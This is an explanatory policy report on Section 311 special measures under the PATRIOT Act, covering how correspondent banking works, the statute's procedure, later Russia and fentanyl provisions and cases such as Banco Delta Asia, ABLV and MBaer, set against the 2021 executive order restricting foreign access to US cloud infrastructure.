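# Section 311 special measures as a model for restricting foreign access to US cloud computing

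## Bank accounts, cloud accounts and the firms in between

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-money-laundering law enacted in October 2001, allows the Treasury Secretary to find "reasonable grounds" for treating a foreign country, a foreign bank, a class of transactions or a type of account as a "primary money laundering concern". The Secretary can then order US banks to take one or more "special measures" against the target, from keeping extra records to closing its accounts. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which applies the same design to cloud computing. The order directs the Commerce Department to write rules that would let it make a finding about a foreign country or person linked to hacking, and then require US cloud companies to refuse or restrict accounts. Commerce proposed such rules in January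 2024.

The comparison between bank accounts and cloud accounts has become more important with the growth of artificial intelligence (AI). A foreign company can rent the advanced chips that train AI systems without importing them, so export controls built around shipments are poorly suited to restricting access. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. Whether Section 311 is a good model for such restrictions depends partly on how bank and cloud accounts work, and on what the US firms that provide them know about the people using them.

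### How a foreign bank pays in dollars

Many foreign banks have no US branch, but their customers need to send and receive dollars. These banks usually hold an account at a bank that operates in the United States. The U.S. Code calls this a correspondent account, which it defines as an account for taking deposits from a foreign financial institution, making payments on its behalf or handling its other transactions. The bank that provides the account is the correspondent, and the foreign bank that holds it is the respondent.

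The example below shows what each bank does in a payment. Its steps follow the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures' *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by a group of central banks, but the companies and figures are invented. A furniture importer owes $40,000 to a timber company in another country. The importer banks with Bank A and the timber company with Bank C. Neither bank has a US branch, but both hold dollar accounts at Bank B in New York.

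1. Bank A takes $40,000, or the equivalent in local currency, out of the importer's account.
2. Bank A lowers the balance in its "mirror account", which is its own record of the money it holds at Bank B.
3. Bank A sends Bank B a payment message.
4. Bank B takes $40,000 out of Bank A's account.
5. Bank B adds $40,000 to Bank C's account.
6. Bank B sends Bank C a payment message.
7. Bank C raises the balance in its own mirror account.
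8. Bank C adds the money to the timber company's account.

No dollars cross a border. If Bank A had $10 million at Bank B beforehand, it now has $9.96 million, Bank C has $40,000 more, and Bank B's total deposits are unchanged. If Bank C had no account at Bank B, Bank B could send the money through a payment system they both belonged to. Either way, two companies with no business in the United States have relied on a New York bank to change its books. If that bank closed Bank A's account, the importer's payment would need another route.

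Bank B's customer is Bank A. The payment message can carry the importer's name, but Bank B never opened an account for the importer and has not checked who the importer is. US rules mostly accept this. According to FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, a chapter of federal regulators' manual for bank examiners, US banks have no general duty to investigate a foreign bank's customers. They must assess the foreign bank itself, including its business, its markets, its record on money laundering and the quality of its home supervision. They must also review the account periodically to see whether the activity fits what they know about its purpose, but they ordinarily need not examine every transaction.

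Bank B can see even less about who is paying when Bank A resells its access. A small local bank with no US account can become a customer of Bank A and send its own dollar payments through Bank A's account in New York. Bankers call this nested correspondent banking. It gives smaller banks a way into the international system, but it puts two foreign institutions between Bank B and the payer. According to the FFIEC manual, one sign of nesting is payments to or from countries where the respondent has no known business. For some higher-risk foreign banks, such as those with offshore licences, the US bank must take reasonable steps to find out whether nesting is occurring.

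### Payable-through accounts

In ordinary correspondent banking, the importer asks Bank A to pay and Bank A instructs Bank B. A payable-through account removes the need for Bank A's instruction. A foreign bank opens the account at a US bank and lets its own customers use the main account or subaccounts directly.

FFIEC's *Payable Through Accounts* describes an arrangement in which a foreign bank gives its customers cheques that draw on its US account. Each customer becomes a signatory, and one account may have several hundred or even thousands of them. They can write cheques and make deposits at the US bank much as a local customer would, but may never have gone through its account-opening checks. Some US banks ask only for a copy of each user's signature card, and in most cases these banks make little or no independent effort to confirm who the users are. A user can also split a subaccount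 into further subaccounts for other people.

The risk here is greater than in the importer's case because strangers operate the account themselves. CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 13*, part of the global rules on money laundering, addresses this risk by requiring a correspondent bank that offers such accounts to be satisfied that the foreign bank has checked every customer with direct access and can provide the results on request. The correspondent still relies on the foreign bank's checks. In 2016 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures reported that banks were scaling back both payable-through accounts and nested relationships, and that traditional correspondent banking was clearly the main type of relationship that remained.

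### Renting a server, directly and through a reseller

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of basic computing resources, such as processing, storage or networking, on which customers run software of their choice. Customers control the operating system and applications, while the provider owns and maintains the hardware. With a finished program, such as an online email service, the supplier decides what the software does. The definition in the 2021 order includes free trials and covers two common forms of IaaS. A virtual private server is a share of a physical machine, which software divides so that each customer appears to have a separate computer. A "bare-metal" server is a whole machine for one customer.

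Suppose a user abroad wants a virtual server in Virginia and opens an account directly with a US provider. On the provider's website, the user enters an email address and a payment card, then chooses the machine's size and location. The provider's system starts the server, usually within minutes, and the user logs in and installs software. The user never has to enter the United States, but the server's outgoing traffic comes from a US IP address.

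Industry respondents told the Department of Commerce that cloud providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally require an email address and a means of payment (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). A provider can also log the internet addresses a customer connects from and measure how much computing the customer uses. None of this verifies the customer's identity. Computer security journalist Kim Zetter notes in Zero Day's *Mind the Gap* that hackers have rented servers in US data centres with stolen credit card numbers and identity documents.

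Now suppose that the same user goes to a reseller, also abroad, that buys cloud capacity through its own account with the US provider and sells it on. The user opens an account with the reseller and pays the reseller. When the user asks for a server in Virginia, the reseller orders one through its own account. The machine and its software may be the same as before, but the US provider's records now show the reseller's name and payments and a running server. Any details about the user are in the reseller's files, if the reseller kept them. The user may also let someone else use the server, which adds another layer between the US provider and the person using it. The Department of Commerce asked in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), its first request for comments on the order, whether US providers collected any information on the "true users" behind resellers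 and how burdensome it would be to track them.

A foreign reseller therefore has roughly the position of a foreign bank with a payable-through account. It holds the account with the US firm, and its customers operate the US firm's system themselves. Direct rental is closer to an ordinary bank account, except that a cloud provider may not know who its own customer is. US banks routinely identify their direct customers, so the people they can't identify are usually the customers of their foreign respondent banks.

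### What the 2021 order set out to fix

The order's stated purpose was to stop foreign hackers from using this gap. In the preamble, the White House said that foreign actors rent US servers for hacking, then move to replacement servers and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain information through legal process. It added that foreign resellers make it easier for these actors to get access and avoid detection. The order called for US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records, and in some cases to limit the access of particular foreign actors. The Biden administration reversed many of Trump's late orders but kept this one, as Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021) reported.

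The most prominent example at the time was the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates and broke into nine federal agencies, among other targets. They leased US servers from Amazon Web Services to control infected machines and collect stolen data, since traffic between two US computers looks less suspicious than traffic to Russia or China. SolarWinds (2021) told the Senate intelligence committee that using several US servers had helped the attackers avoid detection. In a second case, which became public within weeks of the order, Microsoft said the Chinese group behind a series of attacks on its Exchange email software had also leased virtual private servers in US data centres, according to Breaking Defense's *Nakasone Warns Adversaries Hack Unseen in US* (2021).

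These cases support the claim that attackers value US servers, but not the White House's broader claim, in a statement on the day of signing, that abuse of US cloud infrastructure had played a role in "every cyber incident during the last four years". The White House gave no evidence for this beyond naming two hacked companies.

Critics also questioned whether legal process was too slow. US law lets the FBI begin emergency surveillance up to seven days before it gets a warrant, and they told Zero Day that this should be enough. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), replied that the emergency power requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that investigators often do not know who has leased a server. If Gerstell is right, reliable customer records would help with the legal problem as well as the technical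 one.

Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made a different case for the order. He argued that the United States should force foreign hackers off American servers because the NSA can break into servers abroad without going through a US court. On this view, the order could succeed without identifying anyone, as long as it made US servers harder to rent. Neither argument addresses hackers who take over a server rented by a properly verified customer. Smaller providers might also struggle with the cost of the checks.

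### Giving orders to the firm within reach

The banking and cloud regimes both work through US companies because US officials have little direct power over a hacker abroad or a foreign bank with no US office. A bank in New York or a cloud company in Virginia is subject to US law and can close an account, so the government addresses its orders to them. Lawyers and political scientists often call this regulation through intermediaries. Section 311 authorises duties for "domestic financial institutions", and the 2021 order does the same for "United States IaaS providers". In both cases the foreign target receives no instruction, but its US supplier asks it more questions or stops serving it.

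Both texts require the Treasury or Commerce Secretary, before making a finding about a country, to consider whether the United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty with it (an agreement to gather evidence for each other's investigations) and how well US officials have done in getting information from there. This makes it fairly plain that the case for going through the US firm is stronger when the ordinary legal route is weaker.

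The method depends on how well the firm knows its customers, which makes intermediaries such as respondent banks and resellers important. A US bank can close the account of a foreign bank that Treasury names, but the named bank may still send payments through another respondent's account. FFIEC's *Special Measures* (2021) explains that Treasury can therefore also require US banks to tell their other foreign account holders not to give the named bank access, and to take reasonable steps to identify indirect use. Commerce's 2024 proposal would similarly require US cloud providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers. The US firm then becomes responsible for getting a foreign company to do the checking, mainly by threatening to end the relationship.

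This burdens the firms, and both texts require the Secretary to weigh whether a measure would put US firms at a significant competitive disadvantage. Firms can also respond by dropping customers whom no one has accused of anything. Banks told the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures that they were unsure how far they had to "know their customers' customers", and that some foreign relationships no longer brought in enough income to justify the cost of compliance. They were cutting off respondent banks that brought in too little business or came from countries that looked too risky. Those interviews covered anti-money-laundering rules as a whole, so they do not show how much of this withdrawal was due to Section 311.

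## How Section 311 works

Section 311, codified at 31 U.S.C. § 5318A, sets out the steps Treasury must complete before it can require a US bank to collect more information or close an account. Treasury must pick a target, make a finding about it and choose a special measure. The measure determines whether Treasury can act by order or must issue a regulation, and how long the action can last. The statute gives these powers to the Treasury Secretary, who has delegated them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers US anti-money-laundering rules.

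### The target

The four kinds of target under Section 311 are countries, financial institutions, classes of transactions and types of account. An institution qualifies if it operates outside the United States, regardless of who owns it. A class of transactions qualifies if it takes place in or involves a foreign jurisdiction.

A class of transactions can be very broad, or so narrow that it amounts to a list of names. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) covered all cryptocurrency mixing, in which a service pools and shuffles many users' coins so that outsiders cannot easily tell who paid whom. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Transactions Involving Ten Mexican Gambling Establishments* (2025) covered only transactions involving one of ten casinos.

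### The finding

The Secretary of the Treasury must find that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that the target is of primary money laundering concern. The statute defines several kinds of account but not "primary money laundering concern", so the meaning of that phrase comes mostly from the statute's lists of factors. Treasury does not need a criminal charge or a court's approval, and the section does not require a hearing for the target beforehand. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General but does not need their agreement.

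For a country, the statute lists seven factors:

1. evidence that organised criminals, international terrorists or groups involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction or missiles have done business there;
2. how far the country or its banks offer secrecy or special regulatory advantages to people who live elsewhere;
3. the content of its banking supervision and anti-money-laundering laws, and how well officials apply them;
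4. the volume of financial transactions there compared with the size of its economy;
5. how far credible international bodies describe it as an offshore banking or secrecy haven;
6. whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, and how US officials have fared in getting information from it;
7. how much official or institutional corruption it has.

Most of the factors Treasury considers when judging a jurisdiction under Section 311 describe conditions that make laundering easy. If the banks on a small island handle sums far larger than its economy could produce, much of the money is probably just passing through. Treasury can count this mismatch against the island without tracing specific payments.

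When Treasury targets only particular institutions, transactions or types of account within a country, it considers three other factors: how far the target helps people launder money, how far it serves legitimate business, and whether action against it alone would be enough to guard against financial crime. The seven country factors do not mention legitimate business, so Treasury does not have to consider a country's honest banks and companies until it chooses a measure.

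The statute calls the factors in both lists "potentially relevant", gives them no weights or passing threshold, and lets the Secretary consider any other information that seems relevant. Some of that information may be classified. Since 2003 the section has allowed the government to show classified evidence to a reviewing judge in private, without the target present.

A finding does not oblige US banks to do anything until Treasury imposes a measure. FinCEN often publishes the two together. In its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG*, FinCEN made a finding about the Swiss bank but only proposed the measure, which would bar MBaer from holding accounts at US banks.

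### Weighing a measure

When choosing a measure, the Secretary must consult a wider group: the chair of the Federal Reserve, the other federal banking regulators, the Secretary of State, and the agencies that oversee securities, commodity futures and credit unions. The Secretary may also consult other agencies and interested parties.

The Secretary must also consider four matters:

- whether other countries or multilateral groups have taken similar action or are doing so;
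- whether the measure would put US financial institutions at a significant competitive disadvantage, including through undue compliance costs;
- how far it would seriously disrupt the international payment system or legitimate business involving the target;
- how it would affect US national security and foreign policy.

Treasury must think about side effects and explain itself, but the decision remains its own, and it can act even if one of these considerations weighs against doing so. For example, when FinCEN proposed cutting off the bank FBME, it acknowledged that no other country or multilateral group had yet taken similar action, then encouraged other countries to follow its example.

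### Five measures, from records to exclusion

The examples below use the furniture importer's payment again. Bank A, a foreign bank, held a dollar account at Bank B in New York. Suppose Treasury has made a finding against Bank A.

1. Treasury can require US financial institutions to keep records of transactions involving the target, to report them, or both. It can ask for totals or for details of each transaction, including the names and addresses of those taking part, the capacity in which they acted and the beneficial owner, meaning the person who really owns the money. *Example: Bank B reports every payment it makes for Bank A, with the importer's name and address.*
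2. Treasury can require US institutions to take reasonable steps to find out who really owns a foreign person's US account if the account involves the target. Foreign companies whose shares trade on a regulated exchange are exempt. *Example: an offshore shell company receives money from Bank A in its account at Bank B, and Bank B must find out who controls the company.*
3. Treasury can require a US institution to identify every customer who may use a foreign bank's payable-through account, and to collect much the same information that it collects from its customers in the United States. *Example: Bank A's customers write cheques on its account at Bank B, and Bank B must identify each of them.*
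4. Treasury can impose the same duty for correspondent accounts. *Example: Bank B must identify the importer and everyone else whose payments pass through Bank A's account.*
5. Treasury can prohibit US institutions from opening or keeping correspondent or payable-through accounts that involve the target, or set conditions on them. *Example: Bank B must close Bank A's account.*

The measures range from collecting information to banning accounts. A reporting duty lets the importer's payment go through and creates a record of it. The duty to identify a foreign bank's customers is much more demanding, because US banks normally have no general duty to investigate them. The US bank must also meet this duty to keep the account open. If Bank A cannot or will not hand over its customers' details, Bank B has to close the account even though Treasury has not banned the account. For a foreign bank with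 hundreds of thousands of customers, or one whose home country has strict secrecy laws, the effect could be almost the same as a ban.

Treasury may use the special measures in any order or combination. The Federal Reserve's *Imposition of Special Measures* (2025), a letter to its bank supervisors, reports that Treasury has most often chosen the account ban in its Section 311 rules.

Treasury can ban any foreign bank's US account that involves the target, even if the account is not in the target's name. In the Mexican case, FinCEN proposed to stop US institutions from keeping a correspondent account for any foreign bank that used it to process the casinos' transactions. A casino with no US account of its own could therefore lose its access to dollars, because its bank would have to give up either the casino's dollar transactions or its own US account.

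FinCEN's *Special Measure Regarding Huione Group*, a 2025 proposal against a Cambodian financial group, combined an account ban with checks on nested access, the use of other foreign banks' accounts for Huione's transactions. The checks had to be "reasonably designed" to guard against such use, which is a weaker duty than preventing it entirely.

Not all five measures apply to every kind of target. The provisions on records and beneficial ownership mention types of account, but the provisions on foreign banks' customers and on account bans do not. Read literally, the statute lets Treasury respond to a finding against a type of account by collecting information, but not by closing the accounts.

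### Orders, regulations and the 120-day limit

Treasury can impose any of the four information measures by order, regulation or any other means the law permits. It can ban or set conditions on accounts only by regulation.

An order can take effect without public comment. A regulation normally begins as a published proposal that anyone, including the target and US banks, can comment on. The agency considers the comments before it issues a final rule, which may differ from the proposal.

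An order under Section 311 can only temporarily replace rulemaking. Treasury must publish a proposed rule for the same measure with the order, and the order expires after 120 days unless Treasury has issued the final rule by then. If Treasury ordered Bank B on 1 March to report Bank A's payments, it would have until late June to receive comments, consider them and issue the final rule, or the reporting duty would end.

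The statute does not explain why the account ban needs a regulation, but the most likely reason is the harm a mistake could do. A mistaken reporting order takes up some of Bank B's staff time and soon expires, while a mistaken ban could destroy Bank A's dollar business and leave its customers unable to pay their suppliers. Other US banks might also be slow to take Bank A back after Treasury lifted the ban. A comment period lets Bank A answer the accusations before US banks have to act on them, but it also warns Bank A and gives it time to move money or find another route into the dollar system.

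Short summaries of the law tend to omit part of this procedure. An account ban under Section 311 must go through notice and comment, but a reporting order can begin before anyone has commented. Skadden's *In the First Use of Its Section 9714 Powers* (2023) leaves out this difference and says that a Section 311 designation must go through notice and comment. The information measures can operate without a final rule only for the first 120 days, a limit the Federal Reserve left out when it wrote that they need no final rule.

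Unlike an order, a final rule has no expiry date under the statute. Treasury can still reverse itself, and its list of Section 311 announcements includes the withdrawal of its actions against Latvia's VEF Banka and of its designation of Ukraine. Even a modest change to a rule can require another rulemaking. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) proposed adding H-Pay Service PLC to the existing rule, along with a definition of "successor entity". The existing rule stayed in force, but the additions had to go through public comment. A target that can reopen under a new name within weeks can move faster than this procedure.

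The Secretary must notify the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee in writing within ten days of each action, but Congress does not vote on the action.

### How a special measure differs from a freeze

Treasury also has a better-known tool, the blocking sanction, which its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. When OFAC blocks a foreign company, anyone in the United States who holds the company's property must freeze it. The company still owns the property but cannot use it. Americans generally cannot do business with the company without a licence from OFAC.

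Section 311 does not freeze property. Suppose Bank A has $10 million at Bank B. If OFAC blocked Bank A, Bank B would have to hold the $10 million, and Bank A would need a licence to get it back. If FinCEN instead imposed an account ban under Section 311, Bank B would have to close the account, but Bank A could take its money elsewhere.

Section 311 also binds US financial institutions, rather than Americans in general as a blocking sanction does. Under FinCEN's rules, these institutions include banks, US branches of foreign banks, credit unions, securities brokers, futures brokers and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve. An American company could still sell office furniture to Bank A without breaking a Section 311 rule, though it might have trouble receiving payment. Penalties apply to US institutions that ignore the measure.

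Treasury can use Section 311 and sanctions together, because Section 311 leaves its other powers intact. In October 2026, it combined sanctions with a FinCEN measure against the A7 Network, a shadow banking network with ties to Russia that Iran used to evade sanctions. Newsroom America's *Treasury Targets A7 Network Shadow Banking Ring Used by Iran* (2026) reported that OFAC sanctioned the network as a transnational criminal organisation, while FinCEN proposed to prohibit transfers of funds involving its "sub-agents". A ban on transfers is not among Section 311's five measures, and Congress created that power in two later laws.

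### Section 9714 and Russian illicit finance

Section 9714 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Counsel Stack's *Special measures for jurisdictions, financial institutions, international transactions, or types of accounts* prints its text as a note to Section 311. Section 9714 repeats Section 311's phrases "reasonable grounds" and "primary money laundering concern", but the concern must relate to "Russian illicit finance".

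Unlike Section 311, Section 9714 does not require a regulation for any measure. The Secretary may act "by order, regulation, or otherwise as permitted by law". The available measures include all five from Section 311, so on this wording Treasury could even ban accounts by order. Treasury does not have to publish a proposed rule alongside the order, and the order does not lapse after 120 days.

The section also lets Treasury prohibit or set conditions on "certain transmittals of funds", which broadly means sending money from one party to another through a financial institution. The statute leaves the exact definition to the Secretary. This power is useful against a cryptocurrency exchange, which may have no correspondent account for a US bank to close. Under a ban on transfers, a US institution has to refuse money going to or from the exchange even if no foreign bank's account is involved.

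Section 9714 also lacks some of Section 311's other safeguards. It does not list factors for the finding, require the Treasury Secretary to consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General before making a finding, or repeat the four considerations for choosing a measure. It is narrower in one respect, because Treasury cannot use it to name a whole country. A December 2021 amendment added provisions on classified evidence, confidential reports, penalties and injunctions, mostly similar to those that already applied to Section 311.

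FinCEN has treated the section as a sixth measure added to the original five. Its *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting the Transmittal of Funds Involving PM2BTC* (2024), an order against a cryptocurrency exchange, refers to "six special measures" that could protect the US financial system. FinCEN also noted in the order that it had not considered how much business PM2BTC did in the United States. It could issue the order without determining this because the order bound US institutions.

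The procedure can be much faster. FinCEN issued its order against MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange incorporated in the Seychelles, on 6 November 2026 and published it four days later, with a start date of 10 December. The order covered the exchange's subsidiaries, branches and successors outside the United States from the outset, whereas FinCEN needed a second rulemaking to add successors to the Huione rule. On 4 December FinCEN issued another order postponing the start to 9 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026). A target can still send FinCEN information after such an order, but FinCEN has already made its decision by then.

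Treasury can use the faster route even when much of the alleged wrongdoing concerns other countries, provided that it can also show a Russian connection. For example, according to HedgeCo.Net's *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026), Treasury said MEXC had handled at least $16 billion in transactions connected to cybercrime and to Iranian, North Korean and Russian sanctions evasion. It linked nearly $1.5 billion to Russian sanctions evasion.

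### The same design for fentanyl

Congress used the model again in the FEND Off Fentanyl Act of 2024, this time for concerns about illicit opioid trafficking. The provision (section 2313a of title 21, on Congress.wiki) refers to the special measures available under section 9714, which refers to those in Section 311. The new provision adds the power to prohibit or set conditions on transfers of funds, and Treasury can again act by order.

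FinCEN first used the fentanyl provision in June 2025, when it issued orders prohibiting certain transfers involving three Mexican financial institutions, CIBanco, Intercam and Vector (U.S. Treasury, *Takes First Actions Under FEND Off Fentanyl Act*). CIBanco and Intercam were banks, the kind of target for which Congress had designed Section 311's account ban, but FinCEN would have needed a regulation to impose that ban. The fentanyl provision allowed it to act by order against both banks and against Vector, a brokerage.

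In both laws, Congress gave Treasury a faster procedure but limited it to a narrower subject. Skadden described the benefit of section 9714 as "significant latitude" to choose the right mechanism and move quickly. The faster procedure mainly disadvantages the foreign firm, which can't comment before the decision, and US institutions, which can't point out practical problems beforehand. In the MEXC case, US institutions had 30 days between publication and the original start date.

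### Attempts to add a sixth measure to Section 311

Section 311 still has five measures. Counsel Stack's amendment history, which runs through Public Law 119-102, shows no change since 2006, when Congress added the spread of weapons of mass destruction to the factors for a finding. The "sixth" measure that FinCEN and the Federal Reserve mention is the ban on transfers in the separate laws on Russia and fentanyl.

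Some members of Congress have tried to give Treasury that power for all types of laundering. In 2021 Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–13* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), which would have let Treasury impose any special measure by order and removed both the regulation requirement for account bans and the 120-day limit. Congress did not enact those changes. Himes tried again in March 2022 with the *Special Measures to Fight Modern Threats Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), a separate bill to give Treasury a power over transfers. Senator Mark Warner's version died in committee, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (2022).

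The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill, revived the idea. The Senate Banking Committee described the bill's "Special Measure 6" as a way for Treasury to act swiftly against foreign countries, institutions or types of transaction that pose a primary money laundering concern involving digital assets. This version covered a narrower subject than Himes's amendment, but it could have applied to digital asset cases with no link to Russia or opioids. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised it as another expansion of the PATRIOT Act. Cato traced it to Himes's proposals, which it said would let Treasury blacklist transactions involving anyone outside the United States.

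On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 against taking up the bill (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Could Help Crypto Firms Meet U.S. Anti-Money-Laundering Rules*, 2026). Unless a case is linked to Russian illicit finance or opioid trafficking, Treasury still has to write a regulation before it can make US banks close a foreign bank's account.

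## What Section 311 has done in practice

Treasury must issue a regulation to ban a foreign bank's US accounts under Section 311, but most of its cases have ended or stalled before a final rule. Between December 2002 and June 2026, it named 31 targets and issued final rules against 12 of them. Some banks that never faced a final rule collapsed because depositors and other banks began to leave as soon as Treasury published its proposal.

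### Thirty-one targets

These figures come from FinCEN's list of its own actions, *Special Measures for Jurisdictions, Financial Institutions, or International Transactions*, and a table in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Section 311 Process* (2019). They include each of the five First Merchant group companies separately and exclude actions under the later Russia and fentanyl laws.

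| Kind of target | Named | Final rule issued | Withdrawn without a final rule | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign countries | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Foreign financial institutions | 24 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Classes of transactions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Types of account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 12 | 14 | 5 |

Treasury later repealed four of the 12 final rules. The eight that remained in June 2026 covered three countries (Burma, Iran and North Korea) and five institutions: the Commercial Bank of Syria, FBME, China's Bank of Dandong, Iraq's Al-Huda Bank and Huione.

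Treasury has withdrawn cases for different reasons, so a withdrawal does not necessarily mean that Treasury was wrong or that the target reformed. It dropped Ukraine in April 2003, less than four months after naming it, once the country had passed new anti-money-laundering laws. It dropped its case against Latvia's Multibanka in 2006, without issuing a final rule, after the bank tightened its controls. It withdrew its case against Liberty Reserve, a digital currency business in Costa Rica, because the business no longer existed. US prosecutors had shut it down in the same week of 2013 that FinCEN named it.

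Treasury proposed the account ban for 29 of the 31 targets. The exceptions were Ukraine, for which it selected all four information measures, and cryptocurrency mixing, the subject of a 2023 proposal. In 2013, FinCEN proposed a reporting duty alongside the ban for two Lebanese exchange houses, Halawi and Kassem Rmeiti. No information measure has reached a final rule.

The pace has varied just as much. FinCEN took four months to move from a proposal to a final rule against the Bank of Dandong, and almost eight years, from November 2011 to October 2019, to do the same for Iran. US sanctions already shut Iranian banks out of the dollar system, so the delay made little difference. Between February 2018 and October 2023, FinCEN named no new Section 311 targets.

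### Banco Delta Asia, 2005 to 2020

Banco Delta Asia was a small family-controlled bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own financial regulator. On 15 September 2005 FinCEN found it to be of primary money laundering concern and proposed to ban its US accounts. Treasury said the bank had served North Korean government agencies and front companies for more than 20 years and had helped them circulate counterfeit dollars.

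Customers withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. The Macau government installed its own managers and froze roughly $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Treasury had no power under Section 311 to order either step.

Part of the US case was open to dispute. An Ernst & Young review after the finding reported poor controls but concluded that the bank had not introduced counterfeit notes through its bulk cash business in the period under review. By then the money had become a diplomatic problem. North Korea boycotted talks on its nuclear weapons for about a year and demanded the $25 million back.

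FinCEN issued the final rule on 14 March 2007, and within days Treasury agreed that Macau could release the funds. Commercial banks still refused to handle them. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the money to Russia's central bank, which sent it to a Russian bank where North Korea had an account. The US government had publicly supported the transfer, but it could not easily undo the fear its finding had created among banks.

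The bank survived, and its owner regained control later in 2007. The ban lasted another 13 years, until FinCEN repealed the rule and withdrew the finding on 10 August 2020 (FinCEN, 2020). According to the summary reproduced by Visual Compliance (2020), FinCEN planned to reassess whether the bank was still a primary money laundering concern and to consider whether a new rule was needed.

### ABLV Bank, 2018

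ABLV was one of Latvia's largest banks and did much of its business with customers from the former Soviet Union. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN proposed to ban its US accounts. It alleged that ABLV had made money laundering a pillar of its business, that its managers had bribed Latvian officials, and that some customers had links to North Korea's missile programme. It also connected ABLV to the theft of more than $1 billion from three Moldovan banks. ABLV denied wrongdoing.

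Depositors withdrew about €600 million within days. On 19 February the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervised ABLV directly, had the Latvian regulator stop the bank's payments. Four days later the ECB determined that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The shareholders voted to liquidate it on 26 February, 13 days after the proposal was announced and about seven weeks before the public comment period was due to end.

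FinCEN never issued a final rule. In September 2024 it withdrew both the finding and the proposal, saying that later developments had reduced the money laundering risk (FinCEN 2024). By then ABLV had been in liquidation for more than six years.

### Why a proposal can be enough

A proposed rule normally comes with a formal finding and a long public statement of what the government thinks the bank has done, though it does not require anyone to close an account.

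Suppose FinCEN proposes to ban the accounts of Bank A, the furniture importer's bank. Bank B in New York may lawfully keep Bank A as a customer until a final rule takes effect. If it keeps Bank A, it may have to explain to its examiners, and perhaps later to prosecutors, why it continued to move money for a bank that Treasury had publicly accused of laundering. The fees from one small foreign bank rarely justify that risk.

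A bank in Frankfurt that handles euro payments for Bank A has a similar problem, although US law does not require it to act. It needs its own dollar accounts in New York, and after a final rule US banks would probably check those accounts for Bank A's payments. The Frankfurt bank can avoid any suspicion by dropping Bank A completely, including the euro business that the US rule would not cover.

Depositors have even less reason to wait. Most can demand their money at once, but Bank A has lent or invested much of it and cannot raise the full amount in a few days. Even a depositor who believes Bank A's denial should withdraw if other depositors are likely to. Losing its dollar accounts worsens the shortage, because Bank A may own plenty of dollar assets but be unable to use them to make payments. Its home regulator then has to act because the bank lacks cash, whether or not the allegations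 are true.

Depositors can act on the first day of the comment period, before the target has had a chance to answer, which defeats much of the period's purpose. Section 311 also sets no expiry date for proposals. By June 2026, the proposed bans on Halawi and Kassem Rmeiti had stood for 13 years without being finalized or withdrawn.

The damage can reach companies that Treasury did not name. FinCEN proposed a ban on Banca Privada d'Andorra in March 2015, and within a week the bank's Spanish subsidiary, Banco Madrid, sought protection from creditors.

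Some targets survive. Multibanka did, and the Bank of Dandong stayed open even after a final rule. It is a Chinese city bank, so it could presumably rely on local customers and currency. A bank like ABLV, whose foreign depositors hold dollars and can move them easily, is far more exposed.

### MBaer Merchant Bank, 2026

MBaer, the most recent bank to close after a Section 311 proposal, already faced closure in Switzerland when FinCEN proposed to ban its US accounts on 26 February 2026. The Zurich private bank opened in 2018 and took on riskier clients than its larger rivals wanted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said MBaer had moved more than $100 million through the US financial system for illicit actors tied to Iran and Russia. More than $50 million of the alleged transactions related to Iranian oil smuggling, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN's 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer and High-Risk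 Financial Crime* (2026).

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had been investigating MBaer since 2024 and found that 80% of the bank's business relationships carried increased risks and that 98% of the assets it took in came from high-risk clients. About three weeks before FinCEN's proposal, FINMA withdrew MBaer's licence and ordered its liquidation (FINMA 2026). MBaer appealed, and the court suspended the order and barred FINMA from announcing it, so the bank stayed open and the public did not know about the order. On 27 February, one day after FinCEN's proposal, MBaer dropped the appeal and the liquidation began.

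The law firm Willkie (2026) describes the withdrawal as a response to the US threat, and the timing makes that very likely. The US proposal clearly brought the closure forward. However, FINMA had built its own case and might have won in court, in which case the final result would have been the same without the proposal.

Observers disagree about the merits of the US action. In Swissinfo's *'Kiss of death'*, a Financial Times article from April 2026, a Zurich banking executive complains that everyone knew what MBaer was doing and that it went on far too long. The finews.ch article *MBaer Merchant Bank* (2026) calls the American allegations vague and asks why such a small bank attracted Treasury's attention.

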